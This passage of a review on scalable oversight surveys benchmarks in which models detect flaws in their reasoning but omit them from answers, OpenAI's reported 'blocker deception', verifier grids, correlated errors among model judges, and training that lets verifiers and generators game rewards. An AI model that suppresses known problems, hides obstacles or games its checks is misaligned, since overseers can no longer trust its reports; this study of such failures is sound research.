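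Model families differ most when nobody asks for a critique. In *MMPCBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 3,146 flawed questions, most with images. One asks about a structure at the base of the skull but comes with a geometric diagram. The models received no hint that anything might be wrong, and on average they pointed out the problem only 33% of the time. The overall score, out of 100, also reflects how accurately a model diagnosed the problem and how usefully it responded, for instance by asking for the right picture.

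The three Qwen3-VL models, with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters, scored 38.7, 40.4 and 47.4. The three Gemma-3 models, with 4, 12 and 27 billion, scored 10.0, 18.1 and 17.6. Models within a family differed by less than 10 points, but the gap between families could exceed 30. Even the smallest Qwen beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 (35.4) and GPT-5.1 (29.6). GPT-5.1 mentioned only 32% of the problems, compared with 60% for the largest Qwen, though its diagnoses of the problems it did mention were the most accurate. Li and colleagues attribute the differences between families mainly to training.

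This benchmark tests whether models report flaws as much as whether they find them. A model that corrects a mistake without mentioning it counts as having missed it. Every question is flawed, so objecting too readily doesn't lower a model's score.

### Flaws that a model notices but does not report

Many current models write out their reasoning before giving a final answer, and the user may see only the answer. Comparing the two shows whether a model identified a flaw but left it out of the answer. Li and colleagues made this comparison for five models.

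| Model | Flaws identified in the reasoning | Flaws mentioned in the answer | Identified flaws left out of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51% | 40% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 51% | 37% | 34% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47% | 32% | 37% |
| GLM-4.6V | 42% | 16% | 63% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Vision | 44% | 15% | 68% |

The models were about equally good at identifying flaws and differed mainly in what they told the user. On average, their answers omitted 46% of the flaws they had identified while reasoning. From the answers alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have appeared more than twice as good as Doubao at spotting flawed questions.

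*RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) reports a similar test of 11 models on 4,623 flawed requests for recommendations. In one, a user wants a book printed in type larger than 12 points, but the catalog does not list type sizes. The assistant should say so rather than recommend a book and invent its type size. Seven of the models made their reasoning available, so it could be compared with the answer in 31,172 responses. In 6,625 of these, or 21%, the model noted the flaw while reasoning but did not mention it in its answer.

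Chen and colleagues also report a *suppression rate* of 27%, which is the same 6,625 responses as a share of the roughly 24,600 in which the reasoning identified the flaw. This rate measures how often a model that had identified a flaw left it out of its answer, whereas the 21% measures how often a user received such an answer.

Larger models were only slightly better at reporting the flaws they found. For Qwen3.5, the suppression rate was 30% at 35 billion parameters, 26% at 122 billion and 27% at 397 billion. For DeepSeek-V4, it fell from 31% at 284 billion to 26% at 1.6 trillion. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate, 20%, but its reasoning was available for only about three quarters of the requests. If these figures are typical, making models larger will not by itself stop them from suppressing flaws.

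Suppression was more common in responses with longer reasoning. Chen and colleagues sorted each model's responses into ten groups by length of reasoning. In the group with the shortest reasoning, models identified the flaw in 69% of their reasoning texts and 56% of their answers. In the group with the longest, they did so in 70% and 39%, so the gap grew from 13 points to 31. Some of this increase may be an artifact of the 6,000-token limit on responses, since a model that had used nearly 5,000 tokens on reasoning might have had little room left for its answer. Difficult requests may also lead to both longer reasoning and worse answers. But the gap still widened with longer reasoning after the researchers adjusted for the model, the type of flaw and the length of the request.

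On 400 pairs of sound and flawed requests, the models objected to 49% of the flawed requests and only 0.55% of the sound ones, so too many false alarms cannot be why they left flaws unreported. They could presumably have reported many more flaws before unfounded objections became a nuisance.

Leaving out a flaw is sometimes reasonable, however. The suppression rate was 73% for requests that lacked necessary information, but only 12% for requests that depended on information outside the catalog's categories or records. In one request of the first kind, a user asks which of two weight benches can support them and the plates, without saying how much they or the plates weigh. The catalog lists a 600-pound limit for one bench and doesn't list a limit for the other. A model might notice the missing weight, decide that the 600-pound bench is the safer choice anyway, and recommend it. The benchmark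 would count this as suppression, although many customers would be happy with the answer. The rate also depends on how readily a grader treats a passing doubt in the reasoning as an identified flaw.

The flaws in both benchmarks are in the user's request, so neither benchmark measures the CD gap or how often models conceal flaws in their own answers. A model may have different reasons for not mentioning a problem in its own work than for not mentioning one in a badly worded question.

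In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its two new models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". A person who receives a report that looks finished has no particular reason to check whether the model read the file. OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The new models are more capable than GPT-6 Astra, so greater capability does not guarantee fuller reporting.

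### Unable to explain, or not volunteering

A model may leave out a flaw because it cannot explain it or because it does not volunteer the explanation. If the model names the flaw when asked for a critique, it was able to explain it all along. The reasoning texts in MMPCBench and RPCBench already describe the flaw, so no such request is needed to show that the models could explain it. The effect of OpenAI's instructions also suggests that models could have explained many of the flaws they left out.

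FindTheFlaws and the 2022 experiments on summaries both ask for errors, so a model's failure to mention errors unprompted cannot explain the CD gap measured there. The remaining explanations, such as the model judging an answer only by its writing style, are hard to tell apart in a benchmark that asks for a single critique. Asking for several critiques, or about a specific part of the answer, would at least show whether the model could name the flaw with some help.

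The remedies differ too. When a model notices a flaw but doesn't volunteer it, a developer can instruct it to report problems, reward it for doing so, or have someone read its reasoning. In RPCBench, 79% of the flaws were identified in the reasoning but only about 58% in the answers. Reading the reasoning helps only while it is available and still mentions the flaws. A developer who penalized such mentions might teach the model to omit them from its reasoning too.

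None of this helps when a model doesn't state what it knows. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that models encode but do not state. For each question, they collected right and wrong answers and measured how often a scoring method ranked a right answer above a wrong one. Some scores were based on the probability the model assigned to the words of an answer, and others came from a small classifier that read the model's internal activity. Across three openly available models, the classifier's scores revealed on average 40% more knowledge than the models expressed.

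In some cases, the classifier ranked the right answer above all the wrong ones, but the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Asking such a model to be more forthcoming, or sampling more answers and choosing the best, would probably achieve little. The model's internal activity could still help an overseer recognize the right answer if someone else proposed it. This evidence is about short factual answers, and it remains to be shown that models have similarly inaccessible knowledge of flaws in long arguments.

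## Experiments that pair many answerers with many checkers

Self-verification scores mix two effects of scale, because a larger model is a better verifier but may also make subtler mistakes. To separate them, researchers have a set of models answer the same questions and then have each model judge every model's answers, including its own. The results form a grid with a row for each verifier and a column for each generator. Scores within a column differ only in the verifier, and scores within a row differ only in the generator. Self-verification scores lie on the diagonal, where both change together.

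### The same checker misses more of a stronger model's errors

Zhou and colleagues filled in such a grid for GPT-4o and 14 openly available models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They used 12 benchmarks, which supplied 2,347 problems in mathematics, 1,196 on college-level knowledge and 901 on reasoning in ordinary language. Each model answered every problem 64 times. The verifiers then judged eight of each model's answers per problem, four right and four wrong where possible. The verifiers had no answer key and wrote an explanation before each verdict.

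Most verifiers accepted right answers from nearly every generator, and slightly more often from stronger ones. How often they rejected a wrong answer depended heavily on which model had written it. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, with one wrong answer per problem from each, so the gap isn't simply due to strong models failing only on hard problems.

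Two things may exaggerate the fall. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 come from the same developer, and a model may be worse at spotting mistakes like its own. But the pattern held for nearly every verifier, so this can't be the main cause. Answer keys also contain errors, and where the key is wrong, a strong model's right answer counts as a mistake the verifier missed.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall to the kind of mistakes that strong models make. They had GPT-4.1-mini search wrong solutions for contradictions, basic errors and missing final answers, and these became rarer as generators got stronger. Stronger generators' wrong solutions were more often coherent but built on an early mistake.

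In one example, two people each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the model must find the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both pick 2 or both pick an odd prime, so the answer is 1/36 + 25/36 = 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, but then added in the case where the sum is odd and concluded that the sum is always even. The verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, noticed the contradiction and worked out the right answer. GPT-4o left out the case where both people pick 2 and answered 25/36, but its solution was otherwise consistent. Qwen2.5-72B accepted it, repeating the claim that both numbers must be odd. So a verifier that can solve a problem may still accept a wrong solution that looks sound.

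A falling detection rate limits how much checking can improve accuracy, though it does not necessarily let more errors through, because stronger generators make fewer. When GPT-4o filtered answers to 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, the weak and medium generators gained most. Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B in accuracy by 10.3 points before filtering and 2.5 points after.

Song and colleagues likewise found, in smaller grids of Llama-2 and Qwen-2 models, that stronger verifiers widen the generation-verification gap and stronger generators narrow it. The generator's accuracy also affects the gap, but this makes the Llama-2 result more convincing. The three Llama-2 models solved 12%, 22% and 48% of the GSM8K problems. In the two-answer calculation above, a verifier of constant skill gains more as accuracy rises toward 50%, so the gap should have more than doubled from the smallest generator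 to the largest. It shrank instead, which suggests that the larger model's wrong answers were harder to tell from its right ones. For Qwen-2, whose accuracy ran from 26% to 82%, higher accuracy alone could explain part of the narrowing. Song and colleagues also warn that a small model checking a larger one cannot be relied on to improve the larger model's answers.

### Where a better checker helps

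If errors become harder to find, the obvious remedy is a stronger verifier. In Zhou and colleagues' grid, how much this helped depended on the problem's difficulty, which they defined as the average success rate of all 15 models on it.

On medium problems, which the models solved 40% to 50% of the time, verifiers that were better at solving the problems were also steadily better at judging answers to them. The benefit could be modest, though. Qwen3-32B solved about 80% of the medium problems and reached a balanced accuracy of 75%, compared with 70% for a model that solved only half. On hard problems, which the models solved 10% to 30% of the time, balanced accuracy leveled off at about 65% in mathematics and hardly rose in the other two subject areas. On one set of hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B succeeded about 60% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet they judged answers equally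 well.

Verifiers have trouble with hard problems partly because they often solve the problem themselves and compare the results, so a mistake in their own solution leads them to reject a correct answer. In the hard set, 39% of GPT-4o's false rejections contained such a mistake.

This method can do worse than guessing. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It rejects every right answer and accepts a wrong answer whenever the generator picked the same wrong option, which happens half the time if the generator chooses between the wrong options at random. Its balanced accuracy would then be 25%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Zhou and colleagues found balanced accuracy below 50% on the hardest reasoning questions, some of which had only three options.

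On the easiest problems, a model's solving ability no longer predicts how well it checks answers. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of these problems, but their balanced accuracy as checkers differed by about 10 points, because recognizing a subtle mistake takes more than being able to solve the problem.

Using a stronger verifier also helps less when the generator is strong. The gap in usefulness between GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B narrowed as generators improved, and neither raised the accuracy of strong generators by more than about 10 points. This is discouraging for oversight, though the problems counted as hard were those that were hard for these 15 models. A later model that can solve most of them might judge them well, so the plateau isn't a fixed limit on checking.

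### Checking relatives and strangers

Lu and colleagues tested whether the verifier's model family matters. They evaluated 37 models on nine benchmarks, mainly comparing 21 models trained to follow instructions. Each verifier judged its own answers, answers from models of other sizes in its family, and answers from models in other families.

Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Resampling until the verifier accepted an answer helped least when models checked their own answers and most when they checked answers from other families. After being trained to reason, Qwen models gained less from checking themselves and more from checking other families, especially in the newer Qwen3 series.

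Lu and colleagues conclude that verifiers are biased toward solutions that resemble their own. But stronger generators make errors that are harder to spot, and this would produce much of the same pattern without any bias. A strong model checking itself is checking a strong generator, while the other model families it checks are weaker on average, so their errors are easier to spot and their answers leave more room for improvement.

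The gain from a verifier can vary widely just because some generators have more room to improve. In the earlier filtering example, the same verifier added 30 points for a generator that was right half the time but only about 7 for one that was right 90% of the time. A larger gain when the verifier and generator come from different families therefore isn't necessarily due to the difference in family.

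In a more direct test on 12 smaller models, Lu and colleagues measured how similar the generator's and verifier's own solutions were, by converting them into lists of numbers that lie close together when texts are alike. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the solutions were more similar. However, two strong models may also write more similar solutions than a strong and a weak one, so this pattern could still reflect the generator's strength.

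Their second measure largely avoids that problem. It compares different verifiers on the same generator by taking the probability that each verifier assigns to the generator's text and subtracting the generator's average across all verifiers. Across families, verifiers still accepted more wrong answers when they found the text more predictable, and they improved the results less. So verifiers are probably biased toward familiar solutions, although how much of the family effect this explains is unknown. The families also overlap somewhat, because DeepSeek and Qwen were counted as different families even though the DeepSeek models in the study were Qwen models given further training on DeepSeek's output.

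### Shared blind spots

A developer who wants an independent check on a model's answers or code might therefore choose a model from another company. This helps more when the two models make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average rate was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance. The rate was higher for models from the same company or with the same design. It was also higher for more accurate models, even after controlling for company and design.

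Some of this agreement may be less worrying than it looks. The questions that strong models still get wrong may be those with one especially tempting wrong option. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will also count as sharing an error.

Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It overrated models from its own company most. It underrated models more accurate than itself, because it gave no credit for right answers to questions it had got wrong. A weak overseer that grades this way will misjudge a stronger model even without favoritism.

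*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* looks for favoritism after allowing for accuracy. Nine judges graded written answers by 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without a key. The researchers measured similarity separately, from multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Their measure is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would show. This adjustment matters because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions.

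Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice versions (51% against 41%). The effect of similarity was generally smaller for larger judges. The study is correlational, and similarity on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to long arguments.

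The researchers found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. Harder questions explained little of the trend.

Even so, choosing a more accurate checker may do more good than choosing a more independent one. Gorbett and colleagues calculate how often two models both accept a false claim as

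p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. In one of their tests, pairing models from different families reduced ρ from 0.36 to 0.26. If each model accepted 20% of false claims, that reduction would lower the rate of shared acceptance from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate while leaving ρ at 0.36 would lower it to 4.2%. These two models judged fixed claims, however, and errors may be more correlated when one model judges what another has written.

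Adding more checkers does not guarantee a better result either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The vote did worse partly because it gave weak models as much weight as strong ones. Models that got a question wrong also chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so their errors did not cancel out.

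### When a different checker is as good as a stronger one

In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) tested whether a verifier needs to be more capable than the generator or merely different. They used seven models from five families, none larger than 8 billion parameters. They measured how improbable the words of the generator's answer were according to the verifier, rather than asking it for a verdict. They scored this signal by the chance that it rates a wrong answer as more improbable than a right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

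The effect of the verifier's lead in accuracy depended on the task. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, it made no clear difference. Some of the best results came from pairs of models of the same size but different families, such as OLMo-7B checked by Qwen-7B, which scored 0.90. On TriviaQA, where models write short answers to trivia questions, a larger lead helped: pairs with a large lead averaged 0.78, and pairs with a small lead averaged 0.59. This may be because equally capable models often lack the same facts, even when they come from different families. On GSM8K, there was no significant trend.

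Models of the same size can still differ in capability. Qwen-7B answered 72% of the MMLU questions correctly and OLMo-7B only 56%, so that pair had both diversity and a stronger verifier. Gorbett and Jana tested no pair in which the verifier was clearly weaker, the case that matters most for overseeing more capable models. With only about a dozen pairs per benchmark, they could also have missed a moderate trend.

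The choice of signal also mattered a great deal. On MMLU, surprise scored 0.75 for pairs with a clear difference in accuracy, while the probability that the same verifiers gave to "yes" when asked whether the answer was correct scored 0.52. On GSM8K, having the verifier solve the problem and checking whether the answers matched scored 0.90, against 0.62 for surprise. A poorly chosen signal can therefore make two models look like a worse pair than they are.

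### Models that reason at length

Most of the verifiers in Zhou and colleagues' grid wrote fairly short explanations. In an appendix, the researchers repeated the test with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in "thinking" mode, in which the models reason at length before answering. Both still caught fewer errors as the generators became stronger, though the decline seems to have been less steep. They also caught more errors on easier problems, whereas the ordinary verifiers had shown no consistent relation between difficulty and error detection.

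The main trends also held in mathematics for Qwen3-235B, a much larger verifier that does not reason at length. They held, too, when Qwen2.5-72B was told to check step by step or to solve the problem first. The decline is therefore not limited to one prompt or to small verifiers.

All the generators in these tests answered without extended reasoning, so the results don't show how well a reasoning verifier catches a reasoning generator's errors. Lu and colleagues used reasoning models in both roles and found them useful for checking models from other families. But those other families were mostly weaker, so this is little evidence about two equally strong reasoning models from different companies. Having each current leading model check answers from all of them, on problems hard enough that they all still make mistakes, would test that case directly.

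## Training models to check, and giving them longer to do it

Most verifiers in these grids were general-purpose models that gave a verdict after a fairly short explanation. Developers can improve such a verifier without making it larger by training it to check answers or letting it compute longer on each one. Many of the gaps measured so far are therefore partly due to verifiers having little training or time to check answers.

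### How a generative verifier works

Developers make the older kind of trained verifier by adapting a language model to output a single score instead of text, and training it on answers labeled right or wrong. It reads the question and answer once and cannot write out a calculation before giving its score.

A *generative verifier* writes out its reasoning first. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, describe the procedure:

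1. The model reads the question and the proposed answer, with an instruction to verify step by step.
2. It goes through the answer in words, noting any mistakes.
3. It then reads the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The probability that it gives to "Yes" as the next word is the score.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, reasoning afresh each time, and the final score is the average.

With K rounds of reasoning, usually 32 in their experiments, this gives

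score = (1/K) × the sum over k of P("Yes" | question, answer, reasoning k).

In one of their examples, the problem is to work out how much someone saves by replacing a $60 cable package with Netflix, Hulu and Disney Plus. Netflix costs $10 a month, and the other two normally cost $10 each but are 20% cheaper as a bundle. The proposed solution overlooks the word "each", so it prices the bundle at $8 instead of $16 and arrives at $42 instead of $34. A score-only verifier gave this solution 0.999. The generative verifier recalculated the price of the bundle, found the mistake and gave an average score of 0.0015.

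Training such a verifier requires examples of good checking, which the researchers had Gemini 1.0 Pro write. They kept the explanations that ended in the right verdict, but a guess is right half the time, so they also showed Gemini a correct solution while it wrote. They left that solution out of the training examples.

The resulting verifier, a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, chose among Gemini's solutions to GSM8K problems and raised accuracy from 73% to 93.4%. It chose better than Gemini itself did, although Gemini was the more capable model. Most of its advantage over score-only verifiers came from the written reasoning. Verifiers trained to say "Yes" or "No" immediately were at best slightly better than score-only ones. The advantage was small on college mathematics, where selection by the generative verifier reached 56.1% accuracy, compared with 53.0% for the score-only one.

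### Longer reasoning, more votes or direct comparison

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, tested how much longer reasoning helps on difficult material. They collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps, and counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake or built on one. The main score, balanced F1, combines the acceptance rate (TPR) and the error-detection rate (TNR):

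balanced F1 = 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR).

Unlike balanced accuracy, balanced F1 falls to zero when a verifier accepts everything. Llama-3.3-70B had a balanced accuracy of 54.3 but a balanced F1 of only 18.4. These figures imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught only 10% of the wrong ones.

OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss models can reason at low, medium or high effort. Going from low to high effort raised balanced F1 from 61.5 to 74.6 for the 120-billion-parameter model, and from 59.7 to 70.9 for the 20-billion-parameter model. Even at high effort, the larger model caught only about 62% of the wrong steps.

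Majority votes over 4 to 16 low-effort judgements by the 20B model were hardly better than a single judgement. Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking a proof is inherently sequential, so a verifier gains more from thinking longer about each step than from several rushed readings. Voting also cannot remove an error that the verifier makes on most readings.

More votes can still help a model choose among answers. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, found that models picked better proofs as the number of judgements per proof rose to about 32. This is consistent with the result on steps, because if a verifier accepts one proof on 90% of readings and another on 60%, a majority vote passes both, but the average still ranks the first higher. Voting failed again when each proof needed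 its own verdict. GPT-5 accepted 7 of 48 proofs that all contained critical errors, and a majority vote over five judgements did not solve the problem.

Pandit and colleagues also had each of the three models that wrote solutions check its own work. The models usually judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly, which the researchers take as a sign that verifying is easier than solving. But a model that accepted every step would score the same on both measures, so the result shows only that the models usually rejected more wrong steps than right ones.

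A verifier can also use its time to compare answers with one another. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, had models choose among several of their own answers. When a model rated each answer separately from 1 to 10, it often gave so many answers top marks that the ratings could not separate them. On one programming problem, 12 of 16 programs received a 10 although only four were correct, and the chosen program was too slow to pass the tests. In the paper's other method, the model sees two answers together and rates both. It first compares each answer with a few others, then pairs answers with similar records, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament. A win counts for more when the gap between the two ratings is larger.

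A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored about 45% on programming benchmarks when it checked its answers by comparing them in pairs, but only 33% when it rated each one separately. It had 64 calls in total for writing and checking in both cases, so the difference comes from how it was asked to judge the answers. In a test on real software bugs, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight possible fixes for each bug. Taking the first fix solved 26.3% of the problems, using separate ratings solved 28.3%, and using paired comparisons solved 33.3%.

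### Many weak verifiers

Votes are more useful when they come from verifiers that make different mistakes. Saad-Falcon and colleagues built Weaver, which combines 33 openly available reward models and language models, each with at most 72 billion parameters. These verifiers vary widely in accuracy, so in a plain average the poor ones can outweigh the good ones. Weaver converts each score into a yes-or-no vote, drops the least informative verifiers and gives more weight to the accurate ones.

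It estimates the verifiers' accuracy from how often they agree, mostly without an answer key. If two verifiers make independent errors, the amount by which their agreement exceeds chance indicates how well both distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It gets the overall share of right answers from labels for about 1% of the questions.

The researchers drew 100 answers to each question from Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows results for MATH-500 (competition problems), GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), and the average over these two sets and two sets of academic questions.

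| Which answer counts | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first | 78.0% | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| The most common | 83.0% | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Highest plain average of ten reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 69.1% |
| Weaver's choice | 93.4% | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| A right one, if there is any | 98.6% | 81.0% | 91.9% |

Weaver scores 19.3 points higher than taking the first answer, which is 82% of the 23.5 points that perfect selection would add. An existing method in which a model verifies its own answers does no better than taking the first one. So on the same questions, the generation-verification gap can be about zero or nearly 20 points, depending on the verification method.

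The method assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent, which is only approximately true. Adding verifiers helped less and less, because they tended to be wrong about the same hard questions. Weaver also had trouble on AIMO 2024, a difficult mathematics contest outside the four sets, where very few of the answers were right.

### Whether learning to answer teaches a model to check

Developers mostly train models to produce right answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, tested whether this also makes models better at checking answers. They gave Qwen2.5 models two kinds of reinforcement learning on the same mathematics problems. One version of each model earned rewards for right answers, and the other only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right. Half of the solutions it judged were right. Both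 versions then judged another model's solutions and solved new problems.

| Parameters | Verdicts: untrained | Verdicts: trained to answer | Verdicts: trained to check | Answers: trained to answer | Answers: trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Training on answers did not reliably improve verdicts, and it made the 3B model's verdicts worse. The researchers conclude that learning to check helps with answering, but not the other way round. The 7B model fits this conclusion poorly, because both kinds of training improved its verdicts by about five points. The advantage of training on checking fell from 16 points at 1.5B to less than one at 7B. Three models from one family can't establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect this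 asymmetry in much larger models, which the researchers did not test.

The models trained to check answers solved problems about as well as those trained to produce them, and the 7B model did so with a quarter of the text. These averages do not include the untrained models' scores, so they do not show how much either kind of training improved problem-solving.

An experiment with a larger model in programming gives better evidence that learning to check helps with answering. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B to judge about 160,000 programs, which they had labeled by running tests. Its verdicts became 89% accurate, mainly because it accepted fewer wrong programs. Although it was not rewarded for writing programs at this stage, its success rate at writing them rose from about 20% to 26%.

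After the checking stage, the researchers trained the model to write programs, and it scored about 38% on 456 hard competition problems. A model that skipped the checking stage leveled off at about 33%, with answers of similar length. The comparison is not quite equal because the first model had more training in total. But the second had stopped improving, so more of the same training would probably not have closed the gap.

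After learning to check, the model was more likely to write a correct program for problems it could already solve occasionally, but it did not learn to solve new ones. With 256 attempts at each problem, it solved 57% to 59% of the problems both before and after that stage. The improvement resembles the "sharpening" described earlier, where training moves a model's judgement into its answers.

Most of the verifiers in the earlier comparisons had no special training in checking, so their performance is a lower limit on how well models of that size could check. Chen, Wang and colleagues' smallest model gained 17 points without any increase in size. Training's effect on the generation-verification gap is harder to predict, because the same training can improve the answers and leave fewer errors to filter out.

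### Training both together, and checking the checker

If each skill supports the other, developers can train them together. Chen, Wang and colleagues alternated between training the two, which raised average accuracy by 0.9 to 2.5 points over training on answers alone. Singh and colleagues trained a 4B Qwen model both to write programs and to compare pairs of them. For each training problem, this joint version wrote four programs and made four comparisons, while a version trained only to write programs wrote eight. The joint version still did better on the first attempt, by 2.9, 2.7 and 8.7 points on three benchmarks.

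Joint training can also reward a model for getting worse. Singh and colleagues describe a verifier that learns to give every program a middling score, which is never badly wrong but carries no information. They also describe a generator that starts to write empty programs, because the same model does the checking and can earn an easy reward by calling them wrong. They prevented these problems by rewarding only scores close to the correct end of the scale and using only pairs with at least one correct program.

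Training may also make a verifier stricter without making it better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Mahdavi and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on proofs that people had graded. On other contest proofs, the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 23% to 54%. They then tested the model on solutions to problems with known final answers, where half of the solutions were right. The share of accepted solutions that were right went from 60% to 63%, which is within the margin of error, but the share of right solutions that the model accepted fell from 67% to 17%. The researchers suspect that it had learned to recognize features of style, such as missing justifications.

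A stricter prompt worked as well as this training. When Mahdavi and colleagues gave it to the untrained model, 58% of the contest proofs the model accepted were correct. Some of the apparent improvement in checking may therefore come from the model learning how strict to be, which a developer can also adjust by changing the prompt.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to list the problems in a mathematical proof and then grade the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier learns from experts' grades, but if it were rewarded only for giving the right grade, it could invent a flaw in a bad proof and still earn the reward. The researchers therefore added *meta-verification*, a check on whether the listed problems are real, and report that it greatly reduced the number of invented problems.

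Shao and colleagues train the generator to find and fix problems in its own proofs before submitting them. As the generator improves, its proofs become harder to grade, so the researchers put more computation into checking and use the results as new training labels, without human graders. They present this as a way to maintain the generation-verification gap as the generator gets stronger.

With a lot of computation per problem, the model reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university contest. These results show that the system as a whole writes good proofs, but not how much the meta-verification contributed or whether the verifier kept its lead. Labels from the system's own checks could also pass on any blind spot the checks share.

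### What checking costs

Computation spent on checking could instead go to writing more answers. *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two uses on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest. Writing 32 solutions to a problem with a 32-billion-parameter model took about 2.0 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations. Checking each solution once with a generative verifier of the same size took another 3.1 × 10¹⁶, over 50% more than writing them. A verifier that outputs only a score added 2% to the computation used for writing.

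On its own, the score-only verifier chose answers less accurately than a majority vote. A single solution was right 51.9% of the time. Choosing the highest-scoring of 32 solutions raised this to 60.8%, while a majority vote reached 66.6% and combining the votes with the scores reached 69.1%. With modest amounts of computation, this combination beat the generative verifier because it spent nearly all the computation on writing solutions. With large amounts, further solutions added little and the generative verifier did better.

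This comparison somewhat favors the score-only verifier, which had only 1.5 billion parameters. Much of the difference in compute comes from size, and a small generative verifier would also have needed less. Majority voting can't be used for most programs and essays, because two good answers rarely match word for word.

Many reported gains from checking look less impressive once the extra computation is counted. In Zhang, Guo and colleagues' programming experiments, repeated rounds of writing, checking and revising raised accuracy from about 34% to 61%. But the procedure used 7.6 million tokens per problem, while a single attempt used about 60,000. At the same token budget, repeated revision did better than writing 16 programs and choosing one by the model's verdicts, so some of the gain came from using the criticism to improve the program.

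Unequal reasoning time can reverse a comparison across model sizes. On Hard2Verify, the 120B gpt-oss model did better than the 20B model whenever both used the same effort setting, but the 20B model at high effort scored 70.9, while the 120B model at low effort scored 61.5. Comparing only those two scores would suggest that checking gets worse as models grow. Researchers can therefore attribute a trend in the gap to model size only if they hold constant, or at least report, the computation used for each answer and each check.

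## Mathematical proofs: the same models as authors and graders

Most of the mathematics tests so far counted a solution as right if its final answer was right. A proof is valid only if every step follows, so a grader has to judge the reasoning. If the grader objects to a step, a reader can check whether the objection holds. Proofs therefore allow a direct comparison of writing, judging and explaining. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for 11 models in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*.

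### Writing proofs, judging them and giving the right reason

The writing test has 200 undergraduate problems and 45 harder ones, many from doctoral qualifying exams. An automatic grader marked the models' proofs. For the judging test, each model read 888 proofs by various language models and listed the errors in each. An empty list counted as accepting the proof.

Experts had already annotated these proofs, separating fatal errors, which break the argument, from minor slips. One proof is meant to show that the circle is the shortest smooth closed curve around a given area. It shows that a shortest curve would have to be a circle, but not that a shortest curve exists. The experts marked this gap as fatal and a sign error in an earlier step as minor.

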